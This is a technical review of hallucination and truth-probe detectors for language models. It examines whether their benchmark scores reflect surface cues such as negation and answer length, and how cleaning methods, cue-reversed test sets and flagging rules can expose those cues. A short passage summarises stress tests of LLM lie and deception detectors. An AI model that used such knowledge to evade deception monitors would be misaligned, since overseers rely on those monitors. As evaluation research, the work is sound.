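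An artifact could equally explain the shuffled-label results and the agreement across three models, but a survey of 25 models is slightly more informative. On TruthfulQA, the single-layer probe's AUROC rises from 0.865 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for one with 70 billion. Even a very small model can represent an opening "No", so the increase suggests that something harder to compute also contributes. But the probe already achieves most of the gain over chance on the smallest model, which is unlikely to know the facts behind most of these questions.

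Only the steering experiment tests what the model does with the direction. Lee and colleagues added multiples of δ to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 18 and measured how often it chose the true answer in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test. Accuracy varied by 0.058 over the whole range of multiples, or about 47 questions if they used all 817. Accuracy at one end of the range was higher than with any of the ten random directions they tried, and at the other end it was lower than with any of them, so the direction does affect the model's choices.

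Two details weaken the case. First, according to the appendix, adding a positive multiple of δ moves the model away from hallucination, but the paper defines δ as pointing towards the hallucinated answers. One of the signs must be wrong, and if it is the appendix's, the effect is the opposite of what the paper claims. Second, steering along the weights of the full logistic regression, which detects hallucinations much better than δ, changed accuracy by only 0.005. How well a direction detects hallucinations is evidently a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

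### HaluBench and RAGTruth as live tests

*PARALLAX* appears to offer a larger test on free answers, using HaluBench and RAGTruth, which it calls "live-generated". It reports that two supervised probes, DRIFT and SAPLMA, reach 0.91 on HaluBench, while every method stays between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu interpret the HaluBench result as evidence of a real internal signal and the RAGTruth result as the limit of what detectors can do without an artifact.

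Neither benchmark tests a model on its own answers. Niu and colleagues collected RAGTruth's answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B, none of which is among the twelve models in *PARALLAX*. The human labels apply to those published answers, so the hidden states must come from a model processing text that another model wrote. HaluBench, most of which comes from HaluEval, has the same limitation.

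*PARALLAX* contains signs that its HaluBench answers were prewritten. One of its probes, answer expectation, compares the hidden states just before and just after the answer and, according to the paper, works only with prewritten answers. Yet the paper lists the probe's score of 0.966 on HaluBench as one of its three validated results. A diagram also shows an AUROC of about 0.50 on the live benchmarks for TxTemb, the text-only control, but the results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.

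Two further results would be expected if the HaluBench label were easy to read from the text. DRIFT reaches its full score there with only 20 labeled training examples, although it has 49,164 features. It also does as well there with small models as with large ones, with an AUROC of 0.900 for both Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-72B. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, its AUROC ranges from 0.590 with a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.808 with Qwen2.5-72B. These patterns do not prove that the probes rely on the form of the text, because checking an answer against a short source passage could also be easy enough for a small model.

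One result points the other way. SAPLMA scores 0.91 on HaluBench but only 0.54 on HaluEval itself, and if it were just picking up HaluEval's length cue, it should have done well on both. But the 0.54 is surprising, because Lee and colleagues get 0.961 on HaluEval's dialogues with a similar probe, also on the last token, and Aiersilan's linear probes never fell below 0.904 on prewritten pairs. The low score may reflect how Hussain and Kantarcioglu arranged the answers in the HaluEval prompt. They also don't say how many of their 500 HaluBench examples come from each source, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.91 depends on the copied ones. Reporting the AUROC separately for each source would answer this.

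The results table also has two RAGTruth scores outside the range stated in the text. PRISM, a supervised probe, gets 0.39, and a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled completions gets 0.78. The text never discusses the 0.78. If that score is correct, RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark the paper describes.

*Grounding Probes* reached 0.894 on RAGTruth, well above 0.57, also using the hidden states of a model that had not written the answers. One likely reason for the difference is the small sample in *PARALLAX*, which has about 400 training examples. Another may be that the sample leaves out the business descriptions, which have by far the highest hallucination rate. *PARALLAX* describes its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, and 31% of the answers are hallucinated, compared with 43% in the full collection. Without the business descriptions, a probe would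 lose the easy gains from recognizing the task.

### Probes trained on a model's own answers

Recognizing the task can raise a detector's AUROC substantially. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors that use Llama-2-7B's hidden states, testing them on RAGTruth answers that the same model wrote and humans labeled. Its control was a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

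The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the rule's AUROC. The test set has 150 answers for each of three tasks, and 226 of the 450 answers are hallucinated (123 business descriptions, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries). The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 correct ones (12.1%), so its AUROC is (1 + 0.544 − 0.121)/2 = 0.712. In the same comparison, SAPLMA has an AUROC of 0.704, and ReDeEP, which measures how much the model draws on the supplied passage rather than on what it learned in training, has 0.733 to 0.746.

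Pooling tasks can hide a detector's weaker performance on each one. ReDeEP's AUROC is 0.732 for all the answers together, but 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for business descriptions. The pooled score is higher than any of the task scores because the detector mostly separates one task from the others. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a probe to recognize the business descriptions, whose prompts contain structured data, and it made no errors.

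A modest signal remains within each task. Logistic regression on Llama-2's hidden states scored 0.690 on questions, 0.656 on business descriptions and 0.638 on summaries, each with a margin of error of about 0.10. These figures may be too high, because they appear to come from the best layer for each task. With the layer chosen on the pooled data, they fall to 0.572, 0.556 and 0.601. Dubanowska and colleagues needed a control on length or wording within the tasks but did not run one. In *Grounding Probes*, length alone reaches 0.712 on RAGTruth answers to questions, though on a different selection of answers.

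*OpenHalDet* has the broadest results on self-generated answers. Four models answered the questions in 17 datasets, and GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, using reference answers and, where available, known wrong answers. Li and colleagues left out the abstentions, then trained the probes on 60% of the answers and tested them on 20%. The table compares SAPLMA with perplexity, which needs no hidden states.

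| AUROC on own answers (SAPLMA / perplexity) | HaluEval questions | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.819 / 0.795 | 0.752 / 0.558 | 0.703 / 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.856 / 0.825 | 0.769 / 0.616 | 0.780 / 0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.779 / 0.747 | 0.857 / 0.632 | 0.734 / 0.690 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.675 / 0.784 | 0.751 / 0.689 | 0.764 / 0.738 |

On TruthfulQA, a probe trained on a model's own answers reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. The prewritten direction in the Qwen pilot therefore failed because a direction learned from other people's answers was the wrong one, not because hidden states contain nothing useful about a model's own errors. The TruthfulQA test sets have at most about 163 answers, so each figure is uncertain by around 0.07.

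On HaluEval's questions, the probe, which needs access to hidden states, does no better on average than perplexity (0.78 compared with 0.79). The table below compares earlier results for Llama-3.3-70B on prewritten HaluEval answers, from *PARALLAX*, with results on the model's own answers. In the column for the model's own answers, the last figure is also from *PARALLAX* and the others are from *OpenHalDet*.

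| Detector, Llama-3.3-70B | Prewritten answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Agreement of samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Spread of sampled hidden states (Eigenscore) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Model's own true/false judgment | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The detectors that measure the model's uncertainty all improve when the answers are its own, while the supervised probe gets much worse. The prompts, labels and implementations differ, so the exact changes mean little, but Aiersilan's explanation of sampling methods predicts this pattern. The pattern also undermines the conclusion in *PARALLAX* that detection has to rely on hidden states. Hussain and Kantarcioglu inferred this after finding that token probabilities hardly differ between hallucinated and correct answers on TruthfulQA and RAGTruth. However, they measured the probability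 the model assigns to answers written by others, which is different from its uncertainty about its own answers.

The high scores on self-generated answers still need a text-only control, and none of the 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet* provides one. Several use only text, but they measure agreement between samples or the model's stated confidence, not length or wording. On TruthfulQA, true answers often deny something, no matter who writes them, so a probe could learn negation even from a model's own answers. It could also learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, as the question-only predictor of Seo and colleagues did on ParaRel. Li and colleagues report one AUROC for all the RAGTruth tasks together, so SAPLMA's 0.70 to 0.78 there may depend heavily on recognizing the task.

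The weak results in *OpenHalDet* also look slightly better than they should. No AUROC in its tables is below 0.50. With so many near-useless scores, that would be very unlikely unless the paper reported each one in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. On 160 answers, random scores would then average an AUROC of about 0.54 instead of 0.50.

### Transfer between datasets

If a probe responds to truth, it should work at least partly on a dataset it was not trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six collections and tested it on the other five. The 30 results average 0.504, and 21 of them are within 0.05 of chance.

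The best transfer result is 0.725, for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. The paper's explanation is that probes transfer well between benchmarks of the same kind but not between prewritten and live ones. But it classifies HaluEval as prewritten and HaluBench as live. A simpler explanation is that the two benchmarks share examples, though this does not account for the much weaker transfer in the other direction (0.560).

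Three probes score far below chance on HaluBench, at 0.307 (trained on RAGTruth), 0.327 (MedHallu) and 0.346 (the legal questions). A probe that had learned nothing relevant should normally score near 0.5. One possibility is that HaluBench's two classes differ so much in form that almost any direction in the hidden states separates them to some degree, and chance determines whether the score falls above or below 0.5. However, the results on HaluEval don't show the same spread. The table also conflicts with the other results for DRIFT trained and tested on MedHallu, listing 0.401 where the main results have 0.55 and the verification table has 0.890.

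A probe can transfer poorly without relying on artifacts. Lee and colleagues found that the mean shifts for their three datasets are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.116, and argue that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. A false belief about broomsticks may well leave different traces in a model than a dialogue reply that goes beyond its source. In support, they point out that the mean shifts for the two halves of TruthfulQA have a cosine of about 0.85, even though the halves share no question categories.

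That comparison is inconclusive because the two halves of TruthfulQA also share authors, a style of reference answer and a tendency for true answers to contain a negation. A shared artifact would make their directions just as similar. A better test would use two datasets with the same type of hallucination but different authors, or rewrite half of TruthfulQA so that negation no longer predicts the label.

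Different directions also make probes harder to reuse on a new dataset. With 500 labeled answers from the new dataset, the adapted probes of Lee and colleagues averaged 0.703 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset. They see this as rapid recovery, but 0.703 is less than halfway from chance to the fully trained probes' score. They also cite evidence of better transfer elsewhere. Bhatnagar and colleagues reported that their detector, the other DRIFT, generalizes across datasets when models answer freely.

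To test transfer, Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth and tested them on the same model's answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Because the model wrote both sets of answers, the test excludes differences between human and machine authors. SAPLMA scored 0.552 and logistic regression 0.514. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the closest match to SQuAD, did not help (0.500 and 0.509).

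Part of this failure may come from how the AUROC was calculated. For logistic regression, the reported AUROC equals the average recall of the two classes on both RAGTruth questions (0.6900) and summaries (0.6376). This happens when someone computes the AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. The result then depends on the threshold, and a threshold learned on RAGTruth, where half of the test answers are hallucinated, may be badly placed on SQuAD, where about a quarter are. A probe could therefore rank the SQuAD answers fairly well and still appear to be at chance. SAPLMA's figures do not show this pattern, so its near-failure is better evidence that the learned signal does not carry over.

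ReDeEP has no trained weights, but researchers tune its settings on labeled data. For Llama-3-8B, its AUROC on Dolly, another collection of answers based on supplied passages, was 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth, compared with 0.622 when Dubanowska and colleagues tuned it on Dolly itself. On RAGTruth, the drop was much smaller, from 0.754 with settings tuned on RAGTruth to 0.723 with settings tuned on Dolly. This difference would make sense if much of the RAGTruth score comes from separating the tasks, which many different settings would do about equally well.

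## Can surface cues be removed from a benchmark or turned against the detector?

Testing a detector on a model's own answers requires new labels, so researchers will probably keep using prewritten benchmarks too. They can remove the items that carry a cue from such a benchmark, or build a second test set in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Namjoo and colleagues did both for TruthfulQA, where their six-feature audit had an AUROC of 0.715.

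### Removing pairs with Audit-Prune

Audit-Prune is a procedure for benchmarks that pair a correct and a false answer to each question. It removes the pairs that contribute most to the cues. A pair's score depends on three numbers for each feature *f*:

- The pair's gap, Δ*z*_f, is the correct answer's value minus the false answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation in the dataset.
- The average gap is the same difference between the means of all correct and all false answers.
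- The weight, *β*_f, is what the audit's logistic regression gives the feature.

The feature adds |*β*_f| × |Δ*z*_f| to the score if the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap, and adds nothing otherwise.

Suppose the only features are the numbers of negations and words, and correct answers in the dataset tend to have more of both. In one invented pair, the correct answer has one negation and 8 words, and the false answer has no negations and 12 words. The standard deviations are 0.5 negations and 4 words, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.2, respectively. The gap in negations is (1 − 0)/0.5 = 2, which follows the dataset's pattern and adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The gap in length is (8 − 12)/4 = −1, which goes against the pattern and adds nothing, so the pair's score is 1.8. If the lengths were swapped, the score would be 2.0.

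The full procedure has four steps:

1. Score every pair and remove the one with the highest score.
2. Recompute the standard deviations, average gaps and weights on the remaining pairs, and rerun the cross-validated audit.
3. Repeat until the audit's AUROC is at or below a chosen limit.
4. Go through the removed pairs again and put back any whose return keeps the AUROC within the limit, until no more can return.

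With a limit of 0.53, the first three steps removed 403 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and the fourth put 89 back. The resulting 476 pairs form TruthfulQA-476, on which the audit has an AUROC of 0.528 (95% interval 0.503 to 0.557). This estimate is probably a little low, because the procedure chose the pairs to make the audit's AUROC small.

Recomputing the weights after each removal makes a large difference. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583. A fixed order presumably keeps removing pairs with a negation in the correct answer even after negation is equally common in correct and incorrect answers. Negation would then become more common in incorrect answers, a pattern that a retrained classifier can use just as well.

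### What the cleaning discards

Most of the 314 discarded pairs are probably sound questions with correct labels. They were removed only because they follow the general pattern, which is stronger in some subjects than in others. TruthfulQA-476 keeps all 9 pairs in the "Subjective" category and 78 of 100 on general misconceptions, but only 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. Superstitions, myths and the paranormal together drop from 69 pairs to 22. The cleaned benchmark therefore tests a somewhat different mix of false beliefs.

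Some of the loss is avoidable. Removing one pair at a time doesn't guarantee the largest possible set, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. With a limit of 0.56 the procedure keeps 536 pairs, but with a looser limit of 0.57 it keeps only 497, even though those 536 pairs would also have qualified.

Filtering by this score also favors mislabeled pairs. If the labels of a typical pair were swapped, the answer marked as false would contain the negation. The pair would then go against the pattern, get a low score and stay in the benchmark. Mislabeled pairs could therefore make up a larger share of the cleaned set than of the original.

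To check whether cleaning changes the benchmark's results, Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 language models by accuracy on the full and cleaned sets. The rank correlation was 0.915. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.034, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Cleaning changed the ranking slightly more than the average random cut, but not by an unusual amount. A very high correlation is not necessarily desirable, because the ranking should change if some models had gained more than others from the cues. The check covers only models taking the test, and hallucination detectors may differ more in how much they rely on cues.

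Cleaning doesn't change who wrote the answers, so a probe could do well on TruthfulQA-476 and still fail on a model's own answers, as the direction learned from prewritten answers did in the pilot by Lee and colleagues. The method also needs paired answers, so it can't be applied directly to RAGTruth. On HaluEval, where length separates nearly all the answers, it would probably leave very few answers. For benchmarks like RAGTruth, comparing only answers of similar length, as in *Grounding Probes*, keeps more of the data but controls only for length.

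### Filtering without a list of cues

Audit-Prune can remove only the cues its user has listed. Namjoo and colleagues found that adding 13 negative words, such as "without" and "hardly", to their list barely changed the audit's AUROC, so the list covers negation in TruthfulQA well. But other cues can remain, including the kind Feng and colleagues warned about, which depend on the question as well as the answer.

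AFLite, an older method, filters a dataset without a list of known biases. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that methods guided by intuition can only remove the biases researchers recognize. AFLite instead represents each example by a language model's embedding and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. It measures an example's predictability as the share of correct labels from classifiers that were not trained on it. AFLite removes the most predictable examples, retrains the classifiers and repeats. On SNLI, filtering lowered a strong model's accuracy from 92% to 62%.

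Namjoo and colleagues adapted AFLite to pairs, using 64 classifiers and removing ten pairs per round. At 476 pairs, the audit AUROC was 0.603 with AFLite, 0.528 with Audit-Prune and 0.715 with random removal. AFLite reduced the AUROC less than Audit-Prune because it removes any pairs its classifiers can easily get right, whether from a topic, a turn of phrase or a well-known fact, while Audit-Prune removes only pairs that strengthen the six cues.

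This comparison favors Audit-Prune, however, because the final measurement uses the same six features that Audit-Prune is designed to neutralize. If the test used a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, AFLite might well perform better. A fair comparison would use a classifier that neither method uses for filtering, such as one trained on short word sequences.

AFLite's breadth is also a risk, because embeddings contain some knowledge of the world. Removing the pairs that an embedding makes easy could remove true statements that any good model would recognize, leaving a benchmark that is harder but not cleaner. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four test sets with 18 models. On MultiNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45%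 after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models depended heavily on which one did the filtering. The filtered sets also contained a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended more on doubtful labels.

Random removal is a useful control for any such filter. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) adapts AFLite to questions about images and videos and compares each filtered set with one made by removing the same number of questions at random. On MMMU, which has no templated questions and serves as a negative control, filtering had about the same effect as random removal.

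Careful design can make cleaning unnecessary. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) studies legal exam questions that models can answer from the options alone, and concludes that the only thing that prevents this is a property some exams have from the start. In the four-choice part of the exam benchmark LEXam, every option only cites numbered statements in the question, as in "ii and iii", so the options contain no legal claims to judge. A hallucination benchmark can't copy this format, because its answers have to contain the claims.

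### Reversing the cues

A reversed test set gives the false answers the surface cues of true ones. If a detector relies on those cues, it will rate the false answers as more likely to be true.

Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write new pairs of true and false answers about common misconceptions. The true answers were plain assertions of 7 to 10 words. The false ones had 13 to 18 words, opened with a negation, contained two or three negations in total and included one hedge. On whether juice cleanses detox the body, the true answer is that healthy organs remove toxins without special diets, while the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". After a second language model checked the pairs and the researchers verified them against sources, 131 remained.

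They also made 131 natural pairs on open-ended factual questions. For these, they told Claude not to think about negation, hedging or length. They used both sets to test nine classifiers, each a logistic regression on the frozen representations of a different language model. The researchers trained each classifier on all of TruthfulQA, on random subsets of 476 pairs and on TruthfulQA-476. The scores are the share of pairs in which the classifier prefers the true answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

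| Classifier built on | Reversed: full | Reversed: random 476 | Reversed: cleaned | Natural: full | Natural: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| BGE-large | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.458 | 0.649 | 0.603 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.332 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.473 | 0.513 | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.603 |
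| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.492 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.444 | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.634 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.618 | 0.456 | 0.733 | 0.534 | 0.481 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Six surface features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 | 0.679 |

The Llama-3.2-3B classifier scores 0.267 on the reversed pairs after training on all of TruthfulQA, so it prefers the false answer almost three times out of four. Training on the cleaned set raises this to 0.450. Training on random subsets of the same size gives 0.242, so the improvement comes from which pairs were removed, not from the smaller training set.

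A score clearly below 0.5 on reversed pairs is stronger evidence of cue use than a small gap to a text-only control, which leaves open whether the detector used the cue. A detector that ignored the cues and couldn't tell true answers from false ones would score about 0.5 on these pairs, and any ability to tell them apart would raise its score. A score clearly below that must therefore come from something that steers the detector towards the false answers.

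The score also gives a rough lower bound on how often a classifier follows the cues. Suppose it follows them on a share *c* of the pairs and does at least as well as guessing on the rest. Its score is then at least 0.5 × (1 − *c*). For the Llama classifier's score of 0.267, *c* must be at least 0.47. After cleaning, the bound falls to 0.10.

With 131 pairs, guessing would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of trials. Only the classifiers on Llama-3.2-3B and BGE-large fall below that range when trained on the full set, so not all the classifiers rely strongly on these cues. Cleaning significantly improved five of the nine classifiers, or three after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. After cleaning, the Llama classifier mostly stops following the cues, but it still identifies the truth in the reversed pairs no better than chance.

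Le Bras and colleagues found a similar benefit in natural language inference. They tested models on problems where the hypothesis repeats a run of words from the premise but does not follow from it. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% when they trained on data filtered with AFLite, and fell to 19.6% when they trained on a random subset of the same size.

In the bottom row of the table, the six-feature classifier gets every reversed pair wrong even after training on the cleaned set, where those features are almost useless. The score records only which answer the classifier prefers, not by how much, and all the reversed pairs differ in the same way, so very small leftover weights can be enough to get every pair wrong.

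On the natural pairs, none of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly after cleaning, which suggests that cleaning did little harm. But these pairs also contain cues, since the six-feature classifier trained on the cleaned data scores 0.679 on them, higher than any of the nine classifiers trained on the same data. The results on natural pairs are therefore no evidence that the classifiers recognize truth rather than wording.

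Claude often had to write convoluted sentences to fit two negations into the false claims in the reversed pairs. One false answer about Napoleon's height begins "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards", which is hard to interpret and not clearly false. An automated check flagged 40 of the 111 false answers because the rewriting had changed their meaning, and the researchers kept them after confirming the labels. Some errors may therefore come from misreading the sentences. But misreading can't easily explain the improvement after cleaning, because the test sentences stayed the same.

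### Cues that are not in the wording

Researchers can also reverse cues that a text-only control would miss. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. They built three test sets in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a rule that rewards false answers, which makes the false answer the more probable one.
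- **Persona belief:** The model plays a character who privately believes something false.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three, but its training data included correct answers that break an instruction, so its success on the compliance test is less surprising.

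Negating statements can also turn surface cues against a detector. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, which have the opposite labels. A probe that responds only to whether words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, should score an AUROC below 0.5 on the negated statements. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard. By that standard, the probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe that fails on one model may therefore work on a more capable one.

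### Probes that keep a lead under misleading cues

Probes sometimes work despite misleading cues. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict three labels for a user's request to an AI system: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything, as a booking does. The probes used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model replied.

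For the stress test, GPT-5 wrote requests whose wording suggests a wrong label. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. Choo and colleagues fixed the final set of 220 requests before testing any classifier on it. Choosing requests that the text classifiers had already got wrong would have guaranteed the probes a lead.

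| Share of requests with all three labels right | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word frequencies | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probe's lead over the best text classifier grows from 8 points on the main test to 22 on the misleading requests. If the probe had used only the cues available to the text classifiers, it should have dropped to about their level. Probes on three other models score between 58.18% and 62.27% on the misleading requests, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

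The probe still loses 34 points, though not all of that is due to the misleading cues. Each request has misleading cues for only one of the three labels, and the probe gets that label right 79% of the time. On 41 of the 220 requests, it gets that label right but another one wrong, so these requests are also harder in other ways.

This result shows that a hidden-state probe can do more than respond to surface cues, but the task differs from hallucination detection. The wording of a request determines what it requires, so a classifier that understood the text well enough could get every label right, whereas the truth of an answer usually depends on facts outside the text. The text classifiers were also fairly simple, and a language model fine-tuned on the same requests might close the gap, as DeBERTa did in some of Kirin's tests on logic questions.

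## How should flagged results be reported?

Building a cue-reversed test set takes work, and pruning a benchmark like HaluEval might leave almost no examples. Researchers will therefore keep getting high scores on data where the wording alone predicts the label. They can omit these scores, report them like any others, or report them as flagged results, with a note that a control could not rule out an artifact as the cause.

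### The dagger in *PARALLAX*

Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag results in their main table, which gives AUROCs for 22 methods on six collections of answers. A dagger next to a score is supposed to mean that it is within 0.05 of the score for TxTemb, their text-only control. TxTemb has its own row below the detectors, and a final row lists the best "artifact-free" score in each column. The table still includes HaluEval and MedHallu, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that their conclusions do not rely on either.

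Reporting flagged results beside the control's score is better than dropping them. A reader who sees CAA's 1.00 on HaluEval beside 0.98 for a method with no access to the model learns that HaluEval can't distinguish the two methods, and can treat high HaluEval scores in other papers with the same caution. Dropping results also lets authors choose a control based on which results it removes.

Printing the control also lets readers recompute every flag or substitute a stronger control. The checks below are possible only because Hussain and Kantarcioglu published the numbers.

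### Checking the daggers against the rule

The main table has eight daggers, and four of them follow from the rule. The other four mark scores well above the control:

- CAA and the answer-expectation probe both score 1.00 on MedHallu, where TxTemb scores 0.71.
- CAA scores 0.87 on TruthfulQA, where TxTemb scores 0.69.
- Answer expectation scores 0.97 on the legal questions, where TxTemb scores 0.89.

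Both methods need prewritten answers, which may be a good reason to distrust these scores. But the table defines the dagger by the gap alone, so a reader can't tell that some daggers are there for another reason.

Six scores within 0.05 of the control have no dagger in the main table. One is DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval, which is 0.02 below TxTemb. The table lists it as the best artifact-free score on that benchmark, although DRIFT-concat's 0.95 has a dagger. Four more are on TruthfulQA: DRIFT (0.73), answer expectation (0.66) and two methods that ask the model to judge its own answer (0.66 and 0.68). The text describes DRIFT's gap on TruthfulQA as verified, but later gives that gap as 0.04, which is under the 0.05 limit. The sixth is PRISM's 0.80 on HaluBench, where the control scores 0.77. This score does have a dagger in the full table in the appendix.

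In three of the six columns, the "best artifact-free" row doesn't list the highest score without a dagger. It lists 0.53 for the legal questions, 0.57 for RAGTruth and 0.91 for HaluBench, where the highest unmarked scores are 0.64, 0.78 and 0.97. The text's range for RAGTruth also leaves out the 0.78. TxTemb has no score on RAGTruth, so no result there could have been marked with a dagger. Unlike in the other columns, a missing dagger there means that the result wasn't tested, not that it passed.

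Some detectors, including DRIFT, have different scores in different tables. On HaluEval, the method trained on deliberately corrupted answers scores 0.54 in the main table and 0.970 in the verification table. On TruthfulQA, it scores 0.54 in the main table and 0.710 in an appendix that compares ways of corrupting the answers.

The verification table lists a gap of −0.085 for DRIFT's AUROC of 0.890 on MedHallu, which implies a control score of 0.975, the value for HaluEval. With MedHallu's own control, the gap would be +0.18, and the result would meet the criteria for Validated instead of Partial. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe the table as covering every AUROC above 0.85, but it includes only six of the 19 such detector scores in the full results and omits, for example, SAPLMA's 0.911 on HaluBench. Their statement that only three results remain Validated therefore depends partly on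 which results they checked.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also leave it unclear which benchmarks their conclusions rest on. They give weight to TruthfulQA but class it as prewritten in their transfer table and as live-generated elsewhere. They conclude that artifacts inflate scores by up to 0.43, but their only before-and-after comparison, DRIFT on HaluEval, shows a drop of 0.34. An appendix shows a flagged ensemble beating DRIFT by 0.431 on MedHallu, but that difference doesn't measure inflation from artifacts.

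According to the paper, the researchers reran some baselines in April 2026 with corrected code, so the tables may combine results from different runs. The supplement reportedly includes scripts for all 22 detectors and for compiling the results. Running these scripts is the obvious way to find out which of the conflicting scores are right.

### One rule for the whole table

The caption defines the dagger as a gap below 0.05, which taken literally includes every negative gap. All 22 methods on HaluEval would then get a dagger, even SelfCheckGPT, which has an AUROC of 0.43 and clearly isn't exploiting answer length. The rule should therefore give scores far below the control a separate verdict.

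The table below labels the main-table scores of three detectors by comparing each score with TxTemb. A score more than 0.05 above TxTemb is "above control", a score within 0.05 of it is "flagged", and anything lower is "below control".

| Benchmark | Detector | AUROC | TxTemb | Gap | Verdict | Dagger in *PARALLAX* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | CAA | 1.00 | 0.98 | +0.02 | Flagged | Yes |
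| HaluEval | DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.02 | Flagged | No |
| HaluEval | SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.98 | −0.44 | Below control | No |
| MedHallu | CAA | 1.00 | 0.71 | +0.29 | Above control | Yes |
| MedHallu | DRIFT | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.16 | Below control | No |
| MedHallu | SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.14 | Below control | No |
| TruthfulQA | CAA | 0.87 | 0.69 | +0.18 | Above control | Yes |
| TruthfulQA | DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.69 | +0.04 | Flagged | No |
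| TruthfulQA | SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.69 | +0.06 | Above control | No |
| HaluBench | CAA | none | 0.77 | none | Not tested | No |
| HaluBench | DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.77 | +0.14 | Above control | No |
| HaluBench | SAPLMA | 0.91 | 0.77 | +0.14 | Above control | No |

DRIFT gains two flags and CAA loses two. An "above control" verdict is only as reliable as the control, so CAA's perfect score on MedHallu remains suspect, and the results on HaluBench, which mostly copies HaluEval, need a stronger test. DRIFT's verdicts also depend on which of its published scores are correct. With the scores from the verification table, DRIFT would be below the control on HaluEval and above it on MedHallu.

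On TruthfulQA, the rule flags DRIFT and passes SAPLMA, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the two statistically indistinguishable. Reporting an interval for each gap would avoid this. The published intervals for the two detectors extend about 0.025 and 0.023 either side of their scores. If TxTemb's interval is about as wide and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the detectors', the gap is between about 0.01 and 0.06 for DRIFT and between about 0.04 and 0.08 for SAPLMA. Both ranges include 0.05, so both results should be reported as "undecided".

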